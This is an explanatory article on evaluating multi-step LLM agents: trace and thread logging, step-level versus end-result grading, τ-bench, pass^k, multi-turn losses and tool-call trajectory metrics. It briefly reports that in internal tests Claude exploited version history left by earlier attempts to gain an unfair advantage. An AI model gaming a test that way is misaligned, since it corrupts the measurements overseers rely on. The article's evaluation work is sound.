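# Step-level and thread-level evaluation of multi-step LLM agents: how good final outputs can hide failing intermediate steps

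## What an agent run records: steps, traces and threads

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying a database or sending a payment, as well as writing text. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, operate websites and answer customers. An agent may take many actions before the user sees any output, and any of those actions can go wrong.

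Developers can score an agent's end result, such as whether a customer entitled to a refund received one, or the individual steps that led to it. The two scores can disagree. In masking, a step fails but the end result still passes. For example, an agent might read an outdated copy of the refund policy but still issue the correct refund because the old and new versions agree on that case. A test of the end result would count the run as a success, and the fault would remain until a customer arrived whose case the two versions treat differently.

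An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, which *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the agent harness, sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either text or a request to run a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model returns an answer without a tool request.

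### One refund in six steps

Take a support agent for an online shop. A customer writes that her new headphones arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The agent then does the following:

1. It verifies the customer, by passing her name and email address to an identity tool.
2. It looks up the order. A second tool returns one pair of headphones, $60, delivered nine days ago.
3. It reads the policy, by searching the shop's help documents for the rule on damaged goods.
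4. It checks eligibility, by comparing the delivery date with the 30-day limit in the policy.
5. It issues the refund through a payment tool.
6. It replies that $60 is on its way back to her card.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are tool calls. Step 3 is a retrieval, a search that fetches documents for the model to read. Step 4 is reasoning, and step 6 is a model call that produces text for the customer. The list leaves out the model calls that chose each tool, which are also steps and each have an entry in a log.

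### The same run as a log

Agent developers borrowed their log format from distributed computing, where engineers follow one request through many servers. The basic entry is the span. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting such records, defines a span as a unit of work or operation. Each span has a name, a start and end time, a set of attributes and the identifier of its parent span. In simplified form, the refund run looks like this:

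```
trace T1, conversation C7

span  parent  operation     content
01    none    invoke_agent  the whole request, from message to reply
02    01      chat          model requests the identity tool
03    01      execute_tool  identity tool: match found
04    01      chat          model requests the order tool
05    01      execute_tool  order tool: headphones, $60, 9 days
06    01      chat          model requests a policy search
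07    01      retrieval     policy search: damaged goods, 30 days
08    01      chat          model finds her eligible, requests refund
09    01      execute_tool  payment tool: refund accepted
10    01      chat          model writes the reply
```

Span 01 has no parent, so it is the root of the tree. The other nine spans are its children. The tree gets deeper when agents delegate. If the support agent handed the eligibility check to a second agent, that agent's `invoke_agent` span would be a child of span 01, with further model calls as its own children.

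All ten spans carry the same trace identifier, T1, and together they make up a trace, the record of one request. The trace does not need to be stored as a separate object. In OpenTelemetry, the spans define it implicitly through their parent and child links. *Core Concepts*, in the documentation for the open-source logging tool Langfuse, describes a single table with one row per operation, where every row holds a copy of the trace's attributes.

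The customer then writes again to ask how long the payment will take. Her second message starts a second trace, T2, with its own root. T1 and T2 share a conversation identifier, C7, and a set of traces with the same conversation identifier is called a thread. The application has to supply this identifier. If developers leave it out, the log records the two messages as unrelated requests, and evaluators can't score the conversation as a whole.

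A log like this has gaps that matter for evaluation. The eligibility check (step 4) has no span of its own. It appears in the output of span 08, next to the refund request, only if the model wrote its reasoning down. Developers can add a span for it, but *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning and appear only where the framework or its instrumentation emits them.

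The error field also leaves a gap, because a span records an error only when the operation itself breaks, for instance when a tool times out. If the identity tool matched the wrong customer, span 03 would close without an error. AWS's *Understanding input spans* reproduces a record from a demonstration agent whose run took 9.3 seconds, used 2,021 input tokens and 320 output tokens, and ended with the status "OK". That status means the run finished. The record contains nothing about whether the answer was right, so somebody has to add that judgement afterwards.

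Many logs also lack the data needed for such a judgement. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough from May 2026, instrumentation records the model name, token counts and durations by default, but leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. Under that default, the refund log would show that the identity tool ran and how long it took, but not the name it checked. To evaluate steps on anything beyond speed, cost and crashes, a team must therefore choose to store customers' data. AWS stores inputs and outputs as "events", separate from the spans, and its evaluation service needs both the events and the spans to score a session.

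### What the conventions and the tools call these things

The operation names in the log above come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, a shared vocabulary for agent records. The walkthrough shows a real trace with the same structure: an `invoke_agent` span at the top, and below it a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of standard attributes, also includes operations such as `retrieval` and `invoke_workflow`. In that list, the conversation identifier is `gen_ai.conversation.id`, and "conversation", "session" and "thread" are synonyms. The list also has fields for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation. The label is included because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" under one evaluator and "not relevant" under another.

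This vocabulary is still changing. In June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of its core conventions, OpenTelemetry moved its generative-AI definitions to a separate repository. Its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now holds only a notice of the move. Wang reports that the new repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. Field names in older guides may be out of date. Frameworks also differ, so AWS has to recognise an agent's root operation by `gen_ai.operation.name` in logs from one framework and by `traceloop.span.kind` in logs from another.

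Commercial tools mostly agree on the structure but use different terms. A span is a "run" in LangSmith, LangChain's logging product, and an "observation" in Langfuse. Both use "trace" for a single request. LangSmith calls a conversation a "thread", while Langfuse and the monitoring vendors Arize and Datadog call it a "session". In some LangSmith interfaces, however, the `session_id` field refers to the place where an environment's traces are stored, not to a conversation. Anthropic uses "trace" for the complete record of one attempt at a test task, which may include many exchanges with a simulated user. In OpenTelemetry's terms, such a record would usually be a thread.

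### What an evaluator can judge at each level

An evaluator, whether a person or a program, can judge only the data it receives. The choice of level fixes that data.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | Question for the refund agent | Example metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step (one span) | The input and output of one operation | Did this policy search return the rule on damaged goods? | Relevance of the retrieved text |
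| Trace | Every span of one request | Did the agent verify the customer before it issued the refund? | Correct order of tool calls |
| Thread | Every trace of the conversation | Did the customer get what she came for, over all her messages? | Goal completeness: completed, partially completed or failed |

Step scores alone are insufficient because they don't measure whether the steps came in a sensible order. Arize's *Evaluation levels* gives the example of an agent whose tool calls each pass their own check but come in a nonsensical order. If the refund agent paid first and verified afterwards, both calls could still have perfect arguments and return valid results. Thread-level questions require the whole conversation, because a reply that is fine on its own can be useless after the five turns before it.

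An evaluation returns one verdict for the unit it scores, so a thread-level evaluation doesn't score individual steps, even though the evaluator has the data for all of them. If a thread fails on goal completeness, the whole thread is marked "failed" and the policy search inside it gets no score. To count how often searches fail, a developer needs a step-level evaluation that scores each search. OpenAI makes a similar case for grading traces over black-box evaluation, arguing that traces help explain why an agent succeeded or failed.

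Even within one level, what an evaluator can check depends on which span it reads. The input to a `chat` span is the conversation as the model received it, including earlier tool results, while a tool span holds only its own arguments and result. An evaluator that reads span 09 can confirm that $60 is a well-formed amount but can't compare it with the order. An evaluator that reads span 08 has the order, the policy and the refund request, provided the developers stored the content.

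Datadog's *Session-Level Evaluations* lists a typical blind spot for spans, which lack context from other spans, and for traces, which lack the earlier and later turns. It lists none for sessions, but a session evaluation can miss late events. Datadog treats a session as complete after 30 minutes without a new span, evaluates it then, and excludes anything that arrives later. If the customer writes the next morning that no money has come, her complaint doesn't affect the score for her conversation. Datadog's *Trace-Level Evaluators* gives a shorter limit of three minutes for single requests and warns developers of slow agents to expect some late steps to be left out.

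Arize's product has a different limitation, which can mask failed steps. According to Arize's *Trace and session evals*, the ready-made transcript for a session evaluation contains one input and one output per turn, both from the root span. Tool results and retrieved documents are absent unless the developer writes a template that includes them. No judge, however capable, could detect a failed identity check from the ready-made transcript, because it shows only what the customer wrote and what the agent replied. Adding the missing material has a drawback, because a session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, compared with a few hundred for a span, and Arize warns that a judge with more to read is more likely to miss the relevant detail. It advises using the narrowest level that can answer the question.

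Vendors run similar metrics at different levels. Splunk's "agent flow" metric, which checks the agent's path against rules the user writes, runs on the session, while Arize and Datadog would run a check on the order of tool calls on the trace. The amount of data a metric evaluates is therefore a better guide to what it measures than its name.

### Reply, outcome and trajectory

"Final output" can mean either what the agent tells the user or what the agent has done. Anthropic separates the two with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the reply is the message about $60, and the outcome is the $60 payment recorded against the right order in the shop's systems when the run ends.

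Either the reply or the refund can be wrong while the other is right. If the payment tool times out and no refund is issued, but the model confirms it anyway, an evaluator who reads only the conversation will miss the failure. If the refund goes through but the model tells the customer to expect the money in two days when the bank needs ten, an evaluator who queries only the payment database will miss the error.

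The trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps the agent took in one attempt. It can be wrong even when the reply and the outcome are both right. Suppose the agent refunds the right customer and accurately tells her so, but never verifies her identity. Anyone who knew her email address could have obtained the same refund. Checking the reply and the payment record would not reveal the problem, because both are identical to those of a correct run.

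A trace is a tree of records with timings. LangChain flattens the traces of a thread into a trajectory, a single ordered list of human, model and tool messages with each message listed once. Anthropic, however, uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the same thing.

### Graders before and after release

A grader is the logic that scores some part of a run. Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds: code checks, LLM judges and human graders. Code checks are programs that match text, inspect tool arguments or query a database. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an output, a step or a whole trajectory. It can handle open-ended text, but it can give different verdicts on the same input and needs to be calibrated against human graders. How well such judges find a failed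 step has to be tested experimentally. Human graders set the standard for the other two, but they are too slow and expensive to use on every run.

Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation for a refund agent much like this one. An LLM judge scores whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its response on the policy it had fetched. A code check on the outcome requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another check requires calls to the identity, refund and confirmation tools, with a refund of at most $100, and a last one caps the conversation at ten turns. The sample therefore covers the reply and the outcome, but only part of the trajectory, because it lists the required tools without specifying their order. An agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer could still pass the tool check. Anthropic offers the sample to illustrate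 the range of possible checks, and says that in practice evaluations of conversational agents typically rely on LLM judges.

Developers can grade an agent both before and after release. Before release, they run it on test tasks with known success criteria, often with a second model playing the customer. They can repeat each task and start every attempt from a clean environment. A clean start matters because in some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. After release, the same kinds of grader can score live traffic, usually a sample of it. Live traffic includes real customer requests that no test author thought of, but it has no answer key. The author of a test decided in advance that the headphones qualified for a refund, while a grader in production has to work that out from the same order and policy as the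 agent. If the policy search returned the wrong document, a judge that relies on the log has the wrong document too.

Live scoring also determines which runs people read. Datadog's guide suggests an alert for when fewer than 80% of traces pass over 15 minutes, and a rule that sends failed traces to human reviewers, whose corrections help improve the judge. Because the rule selects traces by their overall verdict, a refund run with a failed step but an acceptable result passes and never reaches the reviewers unless that step has its own evaluator.

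## Measuring the end result of a task or conversation

An end-to-end measure scores only what a run produced, not how the agent got there. The simplest one compares the agent's reply with a reference answer written in advance. If a question has one correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, a program can check for an exact match. Free text needs a looser comparison, such as measuring how much wording it shares with the reference, or an LLM judge.

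A matching answer doesn't prove that the agent looked anything up, because the model may have learned the answer in training. To guard against this, *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering nine kinds of agent task, limited its database questions to ones that the best models of the time could not answer directly, and accepted an answer only if the agent had queried the databases.

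Developers can run the code an agent writes. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a reported issue from a Python project and then runs the project's test suite. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The suite accepts any code that behaves correctly, but it can't catch faults in behaviour that no test covers.

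A support agent leaves its result in a database, so evaluators can compare the final state of that database with the state a correct agent would have left.

### Scoring a conversation by its database: τ-bench and τ²-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied this method to simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One of the 115 shop tasks works as follows:

1. The benchmark loads a fictional shop's database, with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
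2. A second language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.
3. The agent talks to her and has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose.
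4. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. The only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card.
5. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts in dollars.

Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the agent has to pass both. The wording of the conversation and the number of times the agent looks something up don't affect the reward.

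The method works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. If Mei's instructions hadn't ranked her two wishes, a faultless agent could have made either change and failed half the time. Yao and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by running every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspecting the tasks it rarely completed successfully. The text check is cruder than the database check, because an agent that swapped the two amounts would still pass if both strings appeared.

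Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the agent followed the correct procedure. The agent might have issued the return without asking Mei to confirm it. The reward doesn't show that the agent used the policy either. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense was enough for most tasks. In the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the same change cut it from 33.2% to 10.8%. Airline scores from this benchmark are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can read a policy than shop scores, which are weak evidence.

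In τ-bench, only the agent can act on the world. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telecom setting in *τ²-Bench* where the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent must talk the customer through repairing a phone. They built each task from small functions. For example, one turns on airplane mode, another turns it off, and a third, called an assertion, checks that the phone has service at the end. Combining such faults gave 2,285 possible tasks, from which they selected 114.

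τ²-bench has five kinds of check:

- a comparison of the final database;
- assertions about particular conditions in the final state;
- a search for required information in the agent's messages;
- a description in plain language of something that should have happened in the conversation;
- a search of the trajectory for the expected actions.

Each task uses some of these checks. For the shop and airline tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success as passing both the database check and the communication check. The telecom tasks use only assertions, which are more permissive than a full comparison. If an agent restored the customer's connection but also moved her to a more expensive plan, the run would fail a full comparison but pass an assertion about the connection.

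These benchmarks can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong. Barres and colleagues had annotators check the simulated customer's behaviour, and in 6 of 50 shop conversations (12%) the customer made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. The rate was 13% for the airline and 6% for telecom. Anthropic reports a different kind of false failure. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had expected, but the benchmark marked the run as failed. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, released *τ³-Bench*, which adds tests with voice calls and large document collections. It also corrects tasks in the existing settings, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

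### What repeated attempts add

A model's output varies between runs, so an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Two measures describe this variation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then:

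```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with k = 4:

```
pass@4 = 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999
pass^4 = 0.9^4     = 0.6561
```

The agent will almost certainly solve the task at least once in four attempts, but it also has about a one in three chance of failing at least once. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistent behaviour. A programmer can generate four solutions and keep one that passes the tests. If four customers ask the refund agent for the same thing, each gets a single attempt, and the shop needs all four to succeed.

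Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently:

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.61% |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, always fails the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

One attempt per task can't distinguish an agent that is slightly unreliable on every task from one with a reproducible fault that a developer can look for. Real agents fall in between. In the 2024 τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

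In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators run each task n times, count c successes, and estimate both measures from those counts:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second formula gives the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 4, it gives 126/210, or 0.6. Raising the observed 90% to the fourth power would give 0.656, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced the first estimator, showed that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives consistently low results.

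The attempts must be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who set n to the number of test cases in a single submission. Running ten test cases on one program checks the same attempt ten times, so the results don't show what the model would write on another attempt.

Running the task repeatedly doesn't expose masking either. If a refund agent reads the outdated policy in all four runs but issues the correct refund each time, its observed pass^4 is still perfect.

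### Partial credit for subgoals

A pass-or-fail score treats an agent that almost finished in the same way as one that never started. Ma and colleagues addressed this with a progress rate, for which they divided each task into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take out an egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. The formula is:

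```
r_t = max over i ≤ t of  [ f(s_i, g_1) + ... + f(s_i, g_K) ] / K
```

Here r_t is the progress rate after step t, s_i is the state of the environment after step i, and g_1 to g_K are the K subgoals. The function f is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, where a program can measure how similar the current state is to the finished one, Ma and colleagues instead used the highest similarity reached so far.

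The refund task could have four subgoals: customer verified, order found, policy found and refund recorded. A run where the payment tool timed out would score 0.75, and a run that ended after the identity check would score 0.25. Both would count as failures under a success rate.

To test the progress rate, four of the researchers rated 60 trajectories per task for progress without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task. The progress rate was most useful for weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, two small models from 2023, completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%.

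Progress rate and success rate can also rank two agents in opposite orders. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues say this happened because the larger model often failed to issue the closing "finish" action on tool tasks.

The progress rate can never fall, because the formula takes the maximum over all states so far. It shows how close the agent came to the goal at its best moment but misses any damage done afterwards. An agent that cleaned the egg and then dropped it on the floor would keep its 0.75. People also have to write the subgoals by hand, which is practical for a benchmark but difficult for live traffic.

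### Measures that need the whole conversation

A customer may pursue one goal over many messages or change her mind halfway. Four properties of a conversation can be meaningfully assessed only across the whole thread.

The first is whether the agent met the user's goal, including any changes the user made to it after the first message.

Evaluating a whole conversation can also include checking whether the agent kept to what the user said earlier. MultiChallenge, a benchmark from Scale Labs, tests whether a model still follows an early instruction, uses facts the user mentioned in passing, avoids contradicting itself, and keeps track of versions while editing a text. The results of such tests depend heavily on the judge and on how clearly the tasks are worded. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta and Siegel, describes replacing the judge with one that agreed better with human raters and revising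 about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous.

The number of turns, which Anthropic's sample refund evaluation caps at ten, measures how much effort a conversation took from the user. A low count is good only if the agent also met the goal, since an agent that refuses every request will have very short conversations.

User satisfaction is the hardest of the four to measure. Developers can ask for a rating or have an LLM judge infer one from the transcript, but a satisfied user may still have received the wrong thing. In one τ-bench run, the simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer accepted it without checking its features. A rating at that point could well have been positive, even though the run failed the database comparison.

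A thread can fail these measures even when every turn passes. Suppose the customer with the broken headphones writes on a Wednesday and says in her first message that she is flying out on Friday and needs a solution before then. The agent verifies her identity and finds the order. Over the next three turns, it checks the policy and correctly tells her that she can have a replacement instead of a refund, that the shop has the same model in black, and that she doesn't have to send the broken pair back first. In her fifth message, she asks for the black pair. The agent orders the right model to the right address at no charge and accurately confirms the order, but it uses standard delivery, so the headphones arrive on Monday, after she was due to leave.

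A judge that scored one message and one reply at a time would pass all five turns, because standard delivery is the shop's default and the customer doesn't ask for anything faster in her fifth message. The average turn score is 100%, but the customer has no headphones for her trip. A judge could catch the mistake at turn five if it received the earlier messages and had instructions to check them for constraints. A database comparison could also catch it, but only if the test's author had put express delivery in the expected state.

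### How much models lose over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue that most multi-turn tests overestimate what models can do because they treat each turn as a separate subtask. In their experiment, which first appeared in 2025, they give a model the same task either all at once or in pieces.

One example in Laban and colleagues' 2025 preprint is a word problem about how long it takes Jay to accumulate 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one at a time in four more messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must then revise this to five.

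The main experiment compared three conditions. In FULL, the model received the original instruction in one message. In SHARDED, a simulated user revealed pieces of the instruction, called shards, over several turns. In CONCAT, the model received all the shards as a list in one message, to test whether the rewording alone lowered performance. Laban and colleagues used about 600 instructions covering Python functions, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times per condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

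Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL, with an average relative drop of 39%. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explained only a small part of the loss. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 in FULL, 86.5 in CONCAT and 46.0 in SHARDED. The scoring even favoured SHARDED, because a model could attempt an answer after each message and the best attempt counted.

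Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues measured a model's best-case ability as the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best case fell by 16% from FULL to SHARDED, while the gap grew by 112%. A thread that succeeds once may therefore fail on the next run, the kind of variation that pass^k measures. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero still left a gap of about 30 points.

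Repeating the information helped only partly. When the simulated user restated every shard in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it received the shards in a single message with no earlier conversation. The final message contained all the necessary information in both cases, so the earlier turns seem to have lowered the score.

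Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate everything after it. Of 157 failed conversations with a pass-or-fail score, 76 had at least one reply whose replacement led to success. Some of these reversals were probably luck, since each conversation had several replies to replace and only 43 of 60 selected effects held up across three runs. But in a control with one model, scores averaged 0.085 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) after replacing a reply than after regenerating the conversation unedited. Most replacements changed nothing, and some made the result worse. An earlier reply can therefore decide the result of a thread, but its position doesn't help identify it, because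 a reply's distance from the final message had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it.

Newer models still do worse in conversation, though the drop is smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on five models but reported the loss as an absolute difference on a 0-to-1 scale, so their figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.211 and Qwen3-14B lost 0.224. Grok 4.5 had the best single-message score of the five but not the smallest loss, so a single-turn ranking is a poor predictor of how much models will lose in conversation. For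 this reason, *TurnWise* (2026) compares models with their own single-turn performance, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse over several turns.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the three conditions to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. For some of these systems, much of the loss already appeared in CONCAT, which involves no conversation. A developer who compared only FULL with SHARDED would have wrongly attributed that loss to the conversation instead of the rewording.

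All of these split-instruction tests use artificial conversations. Laban and colleagues' simulated user always supplies everything the model needs by the last turn, and they expect losses in real conversations to be larger. Tests with more natural follow-up questions also show declines. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. These declines are harder to interpret because the questions differ from turn to turn, and the later ones may be harder.

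*ToolTurns* (November 2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, found a smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Its judge doesn't receive the tool results from earlier requests. If an agent correctly reuses an order number it looked up two requests ago, the judge can't see where the number came from and may mark it as unsupported. *ToolTurns* warns that the size of this effect is unknown, so part of the decline may come from the judge rather than the agent.

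## Measuring individual tool calls

An evaluator can check the tool, the arguments and the result of each call, provided the developers stored them. In the refund example, the payment call might look like this:

```
issue_refund(order_id="8841", amount=60.00, method="original_card")
```

Six questions decide whether a call was right. Code can settle some of them, while others need an LLM judge or a person.

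| Question | Example from the refund run | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need a tool? | A second order lookup returns only what the model already has | Judgement, or code if a test lists the required calls |
| Did it choose the right tool? | It calls `issue_refund`, not `issue_store_credit` | Judgement, or code if a test lists the required calls |
| Are the arguments valid? | `amount` is a number and no required field is missing | Code |
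| Do the values come from earlier observations? | The order lookup returned "8841" and $60 | Code for copied values, judgement for inferred ones |
| Was the call allowed at this point? | The agent had already verified the customer and checked eligibility | Code, if someone has written the rule down |
| Did the agent use the result correctly? | It tells the customer that $60 is on its way, not that it has arrived | Mostly judgement |

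A tool's schema lists its parameters, their types and which ones are required, so a program can check whether a call is valid without information about the task. But a valid call can still contain wrong values. If the model had written "8814" instead of "8841", the call would still be valid, and the shop might refund a stranger's order.

Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, part of the documentation for its Foundry platform, similarly divides a call into parts, with separate evaluators for the choice of tool, the inputs, the use of the output and whether the call ended in a technical error. The input evaluator applies six criteria: groundedness, correct types, correct formats, no missing parameters, no unexpected parameters and appropriate values. Code could check most of these against a detailed schema, but Microsoft uses a judge model for all six. Only one of its nine agent evaluators, which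 compares calls with an expected sequence, works without a judge model.

A sample conversation in the same documentation shows where simple code checks fail. A user asks for a flight "next Monday", and the agent passes those two words as the date. A type check would accept them because the schema declares the date as a string and gives the required format, YYYY-MM-DD, only in the parameter's description. If the agent had correctly converted the phrase to 2026-12-07, a program that searched the conversation for that value would not have found it and might have flagged the argument as invented.

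Code is better suited to rules about which calls an agent must or must not make. Pydantic's *Span-Based Evaluation* describes checks that query a run's spans by name, duration, attributes or position in the tree. One example in the guide is meant to confirm that an agent never called a database-deletion tool, but it passes if any span has a name that doesn't contain `delete_database`. Almost every run has such a span, so an agent that deleted the database would pass too. A correct check fails the run if any span's name contains `delete_database`.

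Whether a call is allowed can also depend on who is asking and when. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses code to check what an agent searched, fetched and cited, and whether the person it was acting for had access to that material at the time. In one case study, two LLM judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. The code check scored it 0.000. One case can't establish how common this is. The method also needs machine-readable access rules, timestamps and required evidence. For the refund agent, the shop would have to record which customer owns each order before code could check that the agent opened only the requesting customer's orders.

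### Comparing a run with a reference sequence

Checks on individual calls can't find a call that the agent never made. For that, evaluators write a reference, a list of the calls they expect. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five ways to compare a run with one:

- **Exact match** is 1 if the run contains the same calls in the same order and nothing else.
- **In-order match** is 1 if every reference call appears in the reference order. Extra calls are allowed.
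- **Any-order match** is 1 if every reference call appears somewhere. Extra calls are allowed.
- **Precision** is the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that also appear in the run.

Suppose the shop has turned the eligibility check and the reply into tools, so that all six steps of the refund task appear in the log as calls. In one run, the agent looks up the order twice and skips the eligibility check:

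```
reference:  verify, order, policy, eligibility, refund, reply
run:        verify, order, order, policy, refund, reply
```

Exact match, in-order match and any-order match are all 0 because the eligibility check is missing. Five of the six reference calls appear in the run, so recall is 5/6.

Precision depends on how the evaluator treats the repeated lookup. Google Cloud's rule counts the calls in the run that also appear in the reference. Both lookups do, so precision is 6/6, or 1. If each reference call can match only one call in the run, the second lookup is an extra and precision is 5/6. Ragas' *Agentic or Tool use*, the documentation for an open-source evaluation library, divides the matching calls by the matching calls plus unexpected extras. That gives 5/6 if the repeat counts as unexpected. The library also combines precision and recall into one score:

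```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

For this run, F1 is 0.83 under one-to-one matching and 0.91 under the looser rule, but you can't tell from either figure that the missing call was the mandatory one. A run that skipped only the closing reply would also have a recall of 5/6. Skipping the reply leaves a customer uninformed, whereas skipping the eligibility check may lead the shop to pay a refund it doesn't owe. Averaging over many runs makes the problem worse. An agent that skips the eligibility check in one refund out of five, and otherwise makes every expected call, has an average recall of 97%.

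The scores also fail to separate harmless changes of order from serious ones:

| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the lookup, skips eligibility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 or 1 | 5/6 |
| Repeats the lookup only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6/7 or 1 | 1 |
| Reads the policy before the order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pays the refund before all other steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

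Reading the policy first makes no difference to the customer or the shop, but paying first means the agent sent money to someone it hadn't verified. The two runs score the same on all five measures.

Matching modes with similar names can have different rules. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes an `unordered` mode that allows no extra calls, whereas Google's any-order match allows them. LangChain's equivalent of any-order match is `superset`. LangChain's `subset` mode requires only that the agent make no calls outside the reference, so a refund agent that verified the customer and then stopped would pass.

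Evaluation tools also differ in how they compare arguments. In a sample dataset from Google Cloud, the agent should switch off `device_2` but switches off `device_3`, an error that a comparison of tool names alone would miss. The F1 score from Ragas counts a call as correct only if its arguments are identical to the expected ones. Its accuracy score gives partial credit. A call with two of three arguments right scores about 0.66, so a refund with the right amount and payment method but the wrong order number would get that score too.

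### When several paths are correct

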